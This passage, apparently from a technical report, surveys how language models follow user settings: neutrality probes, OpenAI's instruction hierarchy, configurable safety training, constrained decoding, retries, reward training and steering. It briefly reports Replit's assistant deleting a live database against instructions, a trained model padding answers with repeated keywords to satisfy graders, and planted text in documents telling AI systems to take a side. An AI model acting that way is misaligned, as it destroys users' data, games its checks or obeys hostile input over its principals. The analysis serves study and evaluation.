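Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The base version took the side that the opening words suggested, left or right. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and completed a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right. The Instruct version wrote balanced text on every political prompt. It described the healthcare proposal in neutral terms and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

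Partisan information was still present in the Instruct version's activations. Earlier work had used a probe fitted to 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in those activations that separated Republican from Democratic tweets well. Tam measured where the 84 prompts fell along that direction. Their scores covered a range of 1.75 in the base version and 0.40 in the Instruct version, so the further training had narrowed the range but hadn't removed the direction.

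Tam then pushed the activations towards political themes, such as attacks on President Biden, while the models were writing. The base version's text shifted towards those themes and called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version kept producing balanced descriptions. Tam concludes that training had disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its text, and that the neutrality is therefore real but fragile.

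The word "cut" seems too strong. In the earlier work, pushing the same Instruct version along the whole partisan direction did change its text, sometimes enough to reverse its stance. The pushes towards single themes moved the partisan score about an eighth as far as a push of the same nominal strength along the whole direction. The Instruct version may just need a harder push than the base version. Its neutrality would then still be a tendency that enough pressure can overcome, as it was in other small models, where the pressure came from ordinary prompts with slanted requests for summaries.

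The study is only indirect evidence of how a model responds when a user tells it to stay neutral. The model's neutrality came from training, and Tam never asked it to be neutral or measured how long it would stay neutral in a conversation. Tam suggests that what a model infers about its user could bring the partisan text back, but didn't test this. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and larger models trained by other methods may behave differently.

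The partisan structure that remains is not a defect in itself, because a model can't summarise the rent-control debate fairly unless it can distinguish a tenant's argument from a landlord's and identify the words each side would object to. Removing that ability would make the summary worse, and probably no more neutral.

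## Safety settings and the limits on what users may change

A model can fail to meet a user's constraint because it counts badly or misreads the request, or because its developer trained it to put someone else's instruction first. In the second case, the result may be what the developer intended, so we also need to know who is allowed to change which setting.

### The order of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them, not even OpenAI in its messages to the model. System rules come second. They also come from OpenAI but can vary, for example with the product or the user's age. Developer instructions rank third and come from the operator, whose system prompt OpenAI calls a developer message. User instructions rank fourth, above only guidelines, which are OpenAI's weakest defaults. The order dates from September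 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in three later updates, the last in August 2026.

Many of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users or operators can change. Each default has a level, which is the lowest level of authority that can override it. Users and operators can both change a user-level default, but users can't change a developer-level one. Changing a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, whereas context alone can change a guideline. For example, asking the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

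| Default or rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length, Markdown formatting, professional tone | Guideline | User or operator, even by implication |
| Objective point of view, honesty | User | User or operator, explicitly |
| Information instead of definitive legal, medical or financial advice, with a short disclaimer | Developer | Operator |
| No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts | System | OpenAI |
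| No content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | Root | Nobody |
| No detailed instructions for causing serious harm | Root | Nobody |

The rent-control request is well within what a user may ask. The 200-word limit replaces a guideline, the request for neutrality repeats a default, and flagging legal risk gives information rather than advice. The model should also write a one-sided case for rent control if the user asks for one. But if the user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, one of OpenAI's own examples, the model should decline and offer a letter that isn't aimed at one person.

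A user who wants a definitive legal opinion with no disclaimer needs the operator's permission, which a law firm might well give in a research tool built for its own solicitors. Without that permission, the model should still help. For example, when someone asks whether to buy a company's shares, OpenAI wants the model to give the case for and against, and it treats a reply that says only that the model isn't a licensed adviser as a violation.

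The objective default is ambiguous in the same way as the word "neutral". OpenAI asks for attention to each position in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A summary weighted by public opinion can differ from one weighted by research, and a user who asks for neutrality repeats the default without saying which weighting to use.

Objectivity is a default that changes only on explicit instruction, so a user's apparent politics shouldn't change it. OpenAI writes that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An OpenAI model fails that standard if it gives more conservative answers because the user mentions being a Republican, and so does ChatGPT if its memory moves an answer slightly towards the user's side. Both effects appeared in the studies by Törnberg and Schimmel and by the Princeton researchers.

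OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default, "with the user in control", and OpenAI has also pledged never to use system messages to compromise that objectivity intentionally. OpenAI also says that customisation in its consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level. That rule is hard to reconcile with letting users drop objectivity, which is one level above a guideline. Someone who types "argue the tenants' side" in a chat is clearly entitled to a one-sided answer, but it is less clear what should happen when the same words are a saved custom instruction.

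Anthropic's neutrality standard applies to its own platforms. Customers who use Claude through the API can configure the model to reflect "their own values and perspectives", provided they follow the company's usage policy. An opinion magazine, for example, could ask for drafts that follow its editorial line. But since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on character traits such as discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible", so an API customer whose system prompt doesn't mention politics probably still gets some of that tendency. The customer doesn't get the Claude.ai system prompt, which Anthropic says can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof.

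### When the operator and the user disagree

If the tenants' charity tells its chatbot to argue for tenants in every answer and a visitor asks for a neutral summary, the chatbot should follow the charity's instruction under the Model Spec. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. A balanced reply, which would normally be correct, would violate the spec here, even though the user may not know about the operator's instruction.

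But the model shouldn't hide the conflict from a user who has explicitly asked for something else. In another example, an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it misleading to give the kilometres without comment. By the same reasoning, the charity's chatbot should first say that it can't provide a neutral summary, then make the case for tenants.

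An operator can prevent this by marking its instructions as confidential. The model may then follow them without mentioning them, and if a user asks about them, it should normally refuse to answer rather than deny that they exist. The user then cannot find out from the model whether it misunderstood the request for neutrality or the operator overruled the request.

When two messages from the same person contradict each other, the later one takes precedence. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume, where plausible, that the earlier context still matters. "Add the landlords' view on repairs" doesn't contradict a 200-word limit, so the model should fit the new point into 200 words. In Kruthof's tests, models under pressure from follow-up requests often stretched the original constraints. OpenAI's guidance makes that behaviour harder to defend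 as deference to the user, at least for an OpenAI model.

Instructions in quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority by default. This protects the user if one of the twelve rent-control reports contains a sentence telling AI systems to favour landlords. But the AI may also treat a word limit in an attached style guide as information rather than as an instruction. The user can solve this by writing "Follow the attached style guide" in the message itself. As an exception, OpenAI expects coding assistants to follow instructions in project files when the user would clearly want that.

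All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with its March 2026 article on the Model Spec, and it reports broad improvement on them from one model to the next. It says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The scenarios cover as many of the rules as possible with only a few examples for each rule, so the charity can't use them to estimate how often a model will follow its instruction.

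### Asking for more caution and asking for less

Users who want more caution rarely run into these limits. They can ask for extra checks, more warnings or no advice at all, and usually the only obstacle is a conflicting instruction from the operator.

An OpenAI root rule requires agents to work within an agreed scope, which can specify the tools they may use, the money they may spend and the points at which they must stop and ask. An agent must keep to that scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can approve a wider one. Under the written rules, "Don't send anything without showing me first" is therefore one of the best-protected constraints a user can set.

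Requests for less caution are harder, because someone else may bear the risk or the user may not have thought about it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant show the user a list before unsubscribing and suggest archiving the emails instead, because unsubscribing and deleting are both hard to undo. It counts deleting the emails straight away as a violation, even though that follows the request more literally.

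A verifier for the declared setting doesn't account for rules that users can't change. Suppose a user saves the instruction "Answer everything in full and leave out all safety warnings", then sends 100 requests. The model complies on 90 of them and adds a warning or withholds something on the other ten, so its compliance with the setting is 90%. If eight of those ten requests fell under a rule that the user can't change, the model was right to depart from the setting in those eight cases and wrong in the other two, which means it handled 98% of the requests as its developer intended.

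Users need the 90% figure to see what the setting does, while anyone deciding whether the model is faulty needs the 98%. A tester who counted the eight departures as compliance would overstate the setting's power. If they were counted as faults instead, a developer could raise the model's compliance score to 98% by removing safeguards, even though the model would then break higher-ranking rules in all eight cases.

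A model that is right not to follow an instruction should also tell the user. When a model can't fulfil an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so and follow the remaining ones. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI's models tend to give the permissible part of an answer rather than refuse outright. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 won't distinguish that partial answer from a full refusal.

Users are allowed to ask a model to be careful, but it may not comply. Replit's AI assistant, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

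An operator can also ask for caution too indirectly, by stating a fact instead of a rule. If a system prompt tells an agent only that "The customer database is live," the model has to infer that it shouldn't change anything. The operator should instead write "Don't change the customer database," which is a rule that a tester can check the agent's log against.

### A safety policy supplied at run time

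Some operators need a safety standard that is stricter in some ways and looser in others. A studio that makes war games needs violent scenes that a general chatbot might refuse to write, and a publisher in a country that prohibits alcohol may want stories with no drinking. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) proposed training a single model to follow any *safety configuration* placed in its system prompt. A configuration is a written description of what the model may and may not produce. One configuration in the paper, for a game studio, allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies, but no severed limbs.

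In the proposal, only authorised people, such as the studio's own safety experts, can submit a configuration. The company that provides the model reviews it, changes it if necessary and gives other users access only to the adapted version of the model. A player who wants severed limbs in the game can't rewrite the configuration, so operators may still change more than users.

### How the CoSA-Score works

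A score for configurable safety has to penalise both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested each configuration with requests that it allowed, requests that it prohibited and requests that mixed the two. A judge gave each answer a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a safety score f of 1 if it followed the configuration or −1 if it didn't. The *CoSA-Score* is the average of h multiplied by f:

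CoSA-Score = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of configurations, M is the number of requests per configuration, and i and j index the configurations and requests. The paper's formula omits the 1/M, but its reported scores make sense only as averages, since a sum over hundreds of requests would be far higher.

Suppose that, out of ten requests, a model gives six fully helpful answers that follow the configuration, gives one that breaks it, and refuses three. Its score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. A refusal counts as 0 whether or not it was justified, so a model that fully answers every permitted request and correctly refuses every prohibited one can still score well below 1. Scores therefore aren't comparable between sets with different shares of prohibited requests.

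Helpful answers can also offset unsafe ones in the score. The automated test had 3,200 requests and eight configurations. The table shows the results for the five configurations built from types of risk that the team used in training.

| Model and method | CoSA-Score | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, configuration in the prompt | 0.264 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o with safety training removed, configuration in the prompt | 0.226 | 51.9% | 24.1% |
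| GPT-4o after the first stage of the new training | 0.361 | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, configuration in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after both stages | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |

The first two rows have fairly similar scores, but one model almost never gave a helpful answer that broke the configuration, while the other did so for nearly a quarter of requests. That difference would matter to a studio making games for children. The third row shows the problem even more clearly, because the score rose although unsafe answers increased from 0.8% to 13.3%. Anyone who uses the CoSA-Score to choose a model should also look at the two percentages.

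### Why a strong instruction follower still failed

Putting the configuration in the prompt helped little by itself. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 0.281 without the configuration, 0.251 with it, and 0.222 when the prompt also contained five example answers. As far as Zhang and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had trained this model to prioritize higher-ranked instructions. Such training determines whose instruction the model follows when two conflict, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at following a long, detailed one.

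A version of GPT-4o trained further to remove most of its refusals still followed operators' safety configurations poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested it. They ran the test because refusals could have been the main obstacle, since a model trained to decline violent requests may keep declining them after the operator has allowed them. With most refusals removed, the model gave more of the helpful answers that operators wanted, but also many more of the ones they had prohibited. Its general ability hardly changed, with a score of 8.98 on a standard conversation test compared with 9.03 before.

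This is good evidence that general skill at following instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a safety configuration. It doesn't fully separate the two abilities, though, because training a model to stop refusing teaches it to answer risky requests, which conflicts with any configuration that prohibits them. The conversation test could easily miss that damage. Ordinary GPT-4o, which hadn't had this extra training, mainly had the opposite problem of giving too few helpful answers.

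### Training a model to follow the configuration

The team's training method, CoSAlign, makes the correct response to a request depend on the configuration. Each configuration allows or prohibits each of eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten handwritten templates turn those into 2,560 different texts.

Zhang and colleagues paired each training request with four configurations, some that allowed it and some that didn't. A model trained on these pairs can't learn that a request for a fight scene is always allowed or always forbidden, because that depends on the configuration in the system prompt. Two versions of GPT-4o, one with its usual safety training and one without, then wrote a range of answers to each pair.

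A judge assigned error points to every answer. An allowed risk added a small penalty, failing to address the request added a larger one, and a prohibited risk added the largest. Suppose the penalties were 0.1, 1 and 3 points. If the configuration allowed violence, a useful fight scene would get 0.1 points and a refusal would get 1, so the scene would be better. If the configuration prohibited violence, the scene would get 3 points and the refusal would be better. Penalizing even allowed risks discourages violence that the request doesn't need.

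From these points the team built about 122,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the better answers, and in the second it learned to prefer them to the worse ones. Llama gave helpful but unsafe answers to 17.2% of requests after the first stage alone, compared with 5.2% after both. The team used only the first stage for GPT-4o, which probably explains much of its 13.3% rate.

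The training also helped with new kinds of configuration, but less. On three configurations that the team had kept out of the training data, involving weapons, drugs or sexual content, Llama's score rose from 0.091 to 0.293, but its unsafe answers also rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The training had small side effects, lowering scores on four general tests by an average of 0.9 points and barely changing results on general safety tests.

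People also judged the trained Llama model on five realistic configurations with 40 requests each. It scored 0.597, with 77% of its answers helpful and safe and 8% helpful but unsafe. Another Llama version scored slightly lower, at 0.580, even after human reviewers had replaced all its unsafe answers with refusals. Even a perfect output filter only removes what an operator prohibits, so it can't supply an allowed answer that the model failed to write.

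The trained model still had difficulty with requests that mixed allowed and prohibited content. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples for the game studio, the user wants a duel between two friends, which the configuration allows, and a parallel sex scene, which it doesn't. The model has to write the duel and leave out the sex scene. The trained model violated the configuration more often on mixed requests than on the others, but only 21 of the 200 requests were mixed, so the error rate for them is uncertain. An operator who tests a written safety policy only with clearly allowed and clearly prohibited requests will miss the cases where the model is most likely to fail.

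## Enforcing a constraint by software or training

If a model doesn't reliably follow an instruction, an operator can put software around it, train it further, or change its internal activations as it writes. Only the software methods guarantee anything, and their guarantees are narrower than most users want.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it only makes likelier | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
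| Constrained decoding | A finished answer has the required form | Correct content in that form | Set-up delay, limits on the schema |
| Token cap | No more than N tokens | A short, complete answer | Text cut off partway |
| Check and retry | The checker accepted every output that goes out | Outputs that really comply | Extra attempts, some requests left unanswered |
| Training | Nothing | Compliance on the first attempt | Computing time, sometimes worse answers |
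| Steering activations | Nothing | The targeted behaviour | Access to the model's internals, sometimes lower accuracy |

### Masking the tokens that would break a schema

In constrained decoding, the model computes a probability for every possible next token as usual, but the software rules out any token that would break the required format before picking one.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains this with a schema for a JSON object with one numeric field, "value". Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can follow what. At the start of the answer, the grammar allows only tokens that open the object, such as a curly bracket. Once the answer reads `{"val`, another opening bracket would make it invalid, so the software blocks that token. The software updates the list of allowed tokens after each token is generated.

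Suppose the number is a proposed cap on yearly rent increases, and the answer so far is `{"value":`. The model's next-token probabilities might look like this.

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 82% |
| - (minus sign) | 10% | 18% |
| " (quotation mark) | 30% | 0% |
| about | 15% | 0% |

As the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software sets the score of every blocked token to minus infinity before it converts scores into probabilities, which makes their probability zero. The probabilities of the allowed tokens then have to add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token s as

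P_C(s) = P(s) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Here Z is 0.55, so "4" rises from 0.45 to 0.82.

A prompt or further training could make the quotation mark less likely, but not impossible. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), masking removes continuations, while the other methods only change their probabilities. OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas scored 93% on the company's own benchmark, and that masking raised the score to 100%.

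### Why the content stays open

The mask in the example can't check whether 4 is the right number. The software would also let the model write 40, which is just as valid.

The mask constrains text even less. An operator could require three text fields in the rent-control summary, "for", "against" and "legal_risk". Every finished answer would then have all three, but almost any token is valid inside a text field, so the model could still put a weak version of the landlords' case under "against". If the operator added a field whose only permitted value was "neutral", every finished summary would carry that label, even if it was partisan.

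In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured the form and content of outputs separately. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters did 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt. Depending on the model, 78.6% to 100% of outputs matched the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them matched with it.

The mask also corrected some content. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", but gave the right prices once the software allowed only numbers. When a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the mask. The schema required at least one action, so the incomplete answer was valid. Another model requested both under the mask, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." There were only 14 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but these cases show that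 a schema check can miss omitted actions and meaningless text.

A required field can even lead a model to make something up. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, so it may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. For example, if an article contains no legal risk, the model might invent one to fill a required "legal_risk" field. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return when the input doesn't fit, and the operator could also allow the field to be empty.

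### Exceptions, costs and the effect on quality

The guarantee covers finished answers. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of fixed values. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the software. In tests for *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), most existing masking tools gave the right verdict on more than 99% of samples, but not all.

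Failures under a mask can be worse when they do happen. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explained that a confused model can get stuck writing technically valid output without closing the object. The user then waits for the output to reach the token limit and pays for all of it.

Masking is poorly suited to enforcing length limits. Anthropic's masks don't enforce a maximum length for text. If an operator's schema includes one, Anthropic's helper software removes the limit, mentions it in the field's description, and in some versions checks the finished answer against it. A grammar could in principle cap the text at 200 words, but it would force the text to stop there even mid-sentence.

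The delay depends on the tool. Chavan found that one program, XGrammar, prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4%. Another, Outlines, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the five models. Anthropic keeps each prepared schema for 24 hours after its last use, so only the first request is slower. Anthropic also adds a description of the format to the prompt, which the operator pays for, and rejects schemas that are too complex.

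Several earlier studies found that strict formats made models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the masks didn't cause this, because those studies often changed the prompt and the expected format at the same time. They offer a proof that masking can't lower the probability of a whole correct answer if that answer fits the schema. Every token in the answer is then allowed, and the software divides each token's probability by a Z of at most 1.

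This holds only when the prompt, format and reasoning are the same. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes sense if the answer is going into a database but less so if a person will read it.

Their experiments support the argument. Six models had to join the last letters of several names. Each reasoned freely, and a larger model then extracted the answer, with or without a mask that also excluded impossible answers. The mask raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. However, requiring the reasoning to be inside the JSON could lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% that way, compared with 89.9% when it reasoned freely and only the final answer was masked. Qwen3-8B did better with everything in the JSON, so an operator should test both.

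### Token caps

A token cap is the simplest guarantee, because generation stops at the limit. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the response then carries a label showing that it reached the cap. Software can check for this label to avoid showing a user an incomplete answer. Anthropic recommends raising the cap or asking the model to continue, but either one gives up the original limit.

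A token cap doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words. With a cap of 350 tokens, a summary made of short words could exceed 200 words. A cap of 200 tokens would almost certainly keep a summary within 200 words, but it would cut most summaries off at around 130 words.

The operator can instead let the model finish, then have a program delete everything after the last complete sentence within the word limit. This guarantees that the output stays within the limit and doesn't end mid-sentence. But an output that runs over loses its ending, which in the rent-control summary might be the legal risk. Deletion therefore works best as a last resort, with the limit set well above the expected length to stop runaway outputs.

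### Check and retry with a perfect checker

A program can also check each finished output and ask for another one if it fails. If each attempt has an independent chance p of complying and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of meeting the constraint, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The software stops at the first success, so it makes about 1.9 attempts per request on average. The remaining 3.1% of requests end with no acceptable output, so the operator has to decide whether to return an error, trim the text or pass the request to a person.

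A harder constraint needs far more attempts. If the model hits an exact word count 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and it takes 22 attempts to raise that chance to 90%.

The assumption that attempts fail independently is weak, because failures tend to cluster on particular requests, as they did in the tests of repeated and reworded prompts. In the extreme case, a model with 50% compliance always succeeds on half of all requests and always fails on the other half, so five attempts would do no better than one. Including the reason for the failure in the retry, such as "214 words, 14 too many", may help, although small models in the study by Cheng and colleagues often overcorrected when given their last error. Despite these limits, Dong and colleagues found that generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones was the best remedy they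 tried for unreliability across related prompts.

### What checker errors do

Now suppose the checker accepts 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. With p at 50%, 47.5% of all attempts are good and accepted, while 5% are bad and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that comply is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) = 90.5%.

More retries don't lower the share of delivered answers that break the constraint, which stays at 9.5%. The software retries only after a rejection, and each new attempt has the same 47.5% chance of being good and accepted and the same 5% chance of being bad and accepted. Retries do reduce the share of requests left without an answer, from 47.5% after one attempt to 2.4% after five.

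Accepting a bad output is worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad output reaches the user, whereas a rejection only means another attempt. If the checker accepted 1% of bad outputs instead of 10%, 99% of accepted outputs would comply, even if it still rejected 5% of the good ones.

A mediocre checker is also less reliable when the model often breaks the constraint, which is when the operator most needs it. With the original checker, 98.8% of accepted outputs comply if the model gets 90% right on the first attempt, but only 70.4% do if it gets 20% right.

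If failures cluster, retries can lower compliance. When a model always fails on half of all requests and each bad output has a 10% chance of passing the checker, the checker will have accepted a bad output on 41% of those failing requests after five attempts. Compliance among all accepted outputs falls from 90.5% with one attempt to about 71% with five. An operator with an imperfect checker should therefore set a low limit on retries and pass repeated failures to a person.

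### Why this works for length and fails for neutrality

A word counter makes essentially no mistakes once someone has decided what counts as a word. If an operator sets a 200-word limit, retries a few times when a summary exceeds it, and trims any that are still too long, no summary over the limit will reach a user. A range such as 180 to 200 words is harder to enforce because trimming can't add words, but retries should still succeed for most requests if the model gets reasonably close.

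For neutrality, the checker has to be a person or an LLM judge, and nobody can state its error rates until someone defines what counts as a neutral answer. When Vlahos and colleagues had models rate the same encyclopedia articles, DeepSeek's model called most of them neutral, while Claude called only a quarter neutral. The two models would therefore filter the same text very differently, and an operator can't find out which filter is better by running more retries.

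The judge may also overlook the same things as the writer. Suppose a model leaves out the tenants' best argument because that argument is rare in its training data. A judge trained on similar data could easily miss the omission. It would then accept nearly every output with this fault, even if its average error rate was low.

Retries can enforce narrower rules, such as giving each side 45 to 55% of the words and avoiding listed terms. These rules are useful if they match what the users care about. But a summary could follow them all and still pair the tenants' strongest argument with the landlords' weakest.

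### Training with a program as the grader

Retries don't change the model, so the operator keeps paying for its failed attempts. Training can make the first attempt more likely to succeed. One common method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, uses a program to grade the model's answers. In the main experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, programs checked which constraints each answer met, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

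They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, on prompts that used IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones. They then tested the model on IFBench, their 2025 benchmark of 300 prompts built from 58 constraint types that weren't used in training.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
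| Rewarded for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The gain on unfamiliar constraints is large, but the trained model still failed most of them, while it satisfied nearly all the familiar ones. That gap may partly reflect difficulty, since IFBench's constraints are also harder. Another experiment gives better evidence of overfitting. The team kept the 29 new types and varied how many of IFEval's own types they added. Adding all of them gave the best scores on IFEval, but the number added made less difference on IFBench. Training on a wider variety of constraints helped more generally, as did putting up to five or six in one prompt, even though no test prompt had more than three.

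These scores date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In Xu and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark, which uses the same 58 constraint types in longer conversations, the best model passed 59.3% of the single-constraint tasks. The tasks differ too much from IFBench's to compare the scores directly, but these constraints clearly remained difficult.

AlpacaEval 2, in the last column of the table, uses an LLM judge to compare general answers. The score fell substantially after the training, from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers met the underlying request, ignoring the constraints, it also preferred the model from before the training. In an extreme example from the paper, a user asked for at least 972 words on how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, with certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model just kept repeating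 the keywords in bold. Other abilities declined much less, and the score on a test of school maths fell only from 84.3 to 83.2.

To reduce the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scored general quality. An answer that met constraints got a bonus if its quality score was above a threshold and a penalty if it wasn't. This restored most of the lost quality but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. They tried only one threshold and one quality model, so a better balance may exist.

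Training and retries work well together for length constraints. The trained model met 89.3% of the length constraints in IFEval, up from 68.6%. Training therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, but if failures were independent, checking each response with a counter and retrying once after a failure would raise the rate to 98.9%.

### Training towards even-handedness

No program can grade text for neutrality, and the examples available for training may be slanted. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn from slanted text and still write even-handedly on request. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer political prompts in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. They trained one version with each answer correctly labeled for its slant, one without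 labels, and one with the labels randomly shuffled.

The team tested the version with correct labels on a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED". It was even-handed on 64.8% of Anthropic's 1,350 paired prompts, compared with 49.8% for the version without labels and 49.4% for the one with shuffled labels. The shuffled version did no better than the unlabelled one, so extra text in the prompt does not by itself explain the gain. The correctly labelled version also refused less often, in 0.5% of responses, compared with 3.8% for the unlabelled version and 3.5% for the shuffled one.

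However, the original model, without extra training, scored 82.0% when told to be unbiased. It was much more even-handed than any trained version, though it refused more often, at 8.7%. Training on slanted data therefore made the model much less even-handed, and the labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The experiment is useful to a developer who has only slanted data, but it gives an operator no reason to prefer this training to a plain instruction. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have favoured familiar writing, since it came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers.

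### Steering compared with asking

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. In a simple version, researchers run the model on many questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", and average the difference in its activations. They then add that average to the activations while the model answers new questions without the instruction.

*RealControlBench* compared several such methods with putting the instruction in the prompt. It used five constraints: all lowercase, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the exact closing sentence "Hope this helps!" A program checked whether each answer met the constraint, and an LLM judge checked whether the answer was coherent and addressed the question.

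| Average success on five constraints | Neither | Instruction in the prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |

Written instructions raised compliance by about 90 points, while the best steering raised it by 28 to 36. Lowercase was among the easier constraints to enforce by steering, but no steering method produced the fixed closing sentence on any model. An average shift in activations is plausibly much better at producing a general habit than at producing an exact string of words.

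The steered models received no written instruction, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering and a prompt together could work better than a prompt alone. All three models are small, and none of the five constraints involved political neutrality. Steering did slightly better than prompting on some of the benchmark's other tasks, such as using tools over several turns. On that task, the best steering method succeeded in 10.5% of Qwen's conversations and prompting in 9.5%.

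Steering could also have a smaller effect than prompting and lower accuracy more. On maths problems, asking Llama for shorter reasoning cut its length by 29.6% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The steering method that shortened the reasoning most cut it by 22.8% and lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

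## Testing a system against its declared settings

An operator can test the rent-control request with a word counter, an LLM judge and a few human graders. The hardest decisions come before the system produces any output, when the tester has to define each setting without knowing which definition would give the best score. Suppose the product also accepts attached files, and its instructions include "read each file individually".

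| Declared setting | What the tester decides in advance | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 words | Headings and closing offers count; a hyphenated word counts once | Program |
| Neutral | Each side's three strongest arguments, in terms its supporters would accept, and no verdict | LLM judge, checked against human graders |
| Flag any legal risk | Risk to landlord or tenant under local law, or "none found" | Program for the label, housing lawyer for the content |
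| Read each file individually | One read operation per file, all before the summary starts | Program that checks the log |

Another tester might define neutrality differently, and an operator who cares most about equal help for both sides should use paired prompts instead. Either way, readers can use the written definition to understand what a result such as "90% neutral" means.

### Matched runs on real requests

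The tasks should resemble real use, so the tester might draw 60 policy requests at random from the product's records instead of inventing 60 questions about rent control. Some should involve no legal risk, because otherwise a system that warned of a lawsuit in every summary would score 100% on the setting for legal warnings. If users often attach long reports or make requests late in a conversation, the sample should include those cases too.

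For the three settings that apply to the text, the tester needs four versions of the system, one with all three settings and three that each leave out a different one. Comparing them shows what each setting does while the others are in force, and reveals side effects, such as summaries that become more balanced when the word limit is removed. Everything else has to stay the same. Developers can change a hosted model without notice, so the tester should alternate between the four versions over the same period.

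In the full version, the tester words the settings in five plausible ways and sends each of the 60 requests four times per wording, for 60 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 outputs. The other three versions need only one wording and produce 240 outputs each, which brings the total to 1,920. Graders shouldn't know which version an output came from. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Setting | Average over five wordings | Worst wording | Effect of the setting |
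|---|---|---|---|
| At most 200 words | 94% | 86% | 63 points |
| Neutral | 90% | 87% | 4 points |
| Flag any legal risk | 88% | 80% | 66 points |
| All three together | 76% | 66% | – |

The average for neutrality is nearly as high as for the word limit, but the model was almost as neutral without the instruction. About a quarter of the summaries break at least one setting (bottom row). The tester could add reliable@k, which here is the share of requests for which all five wordings succeed.

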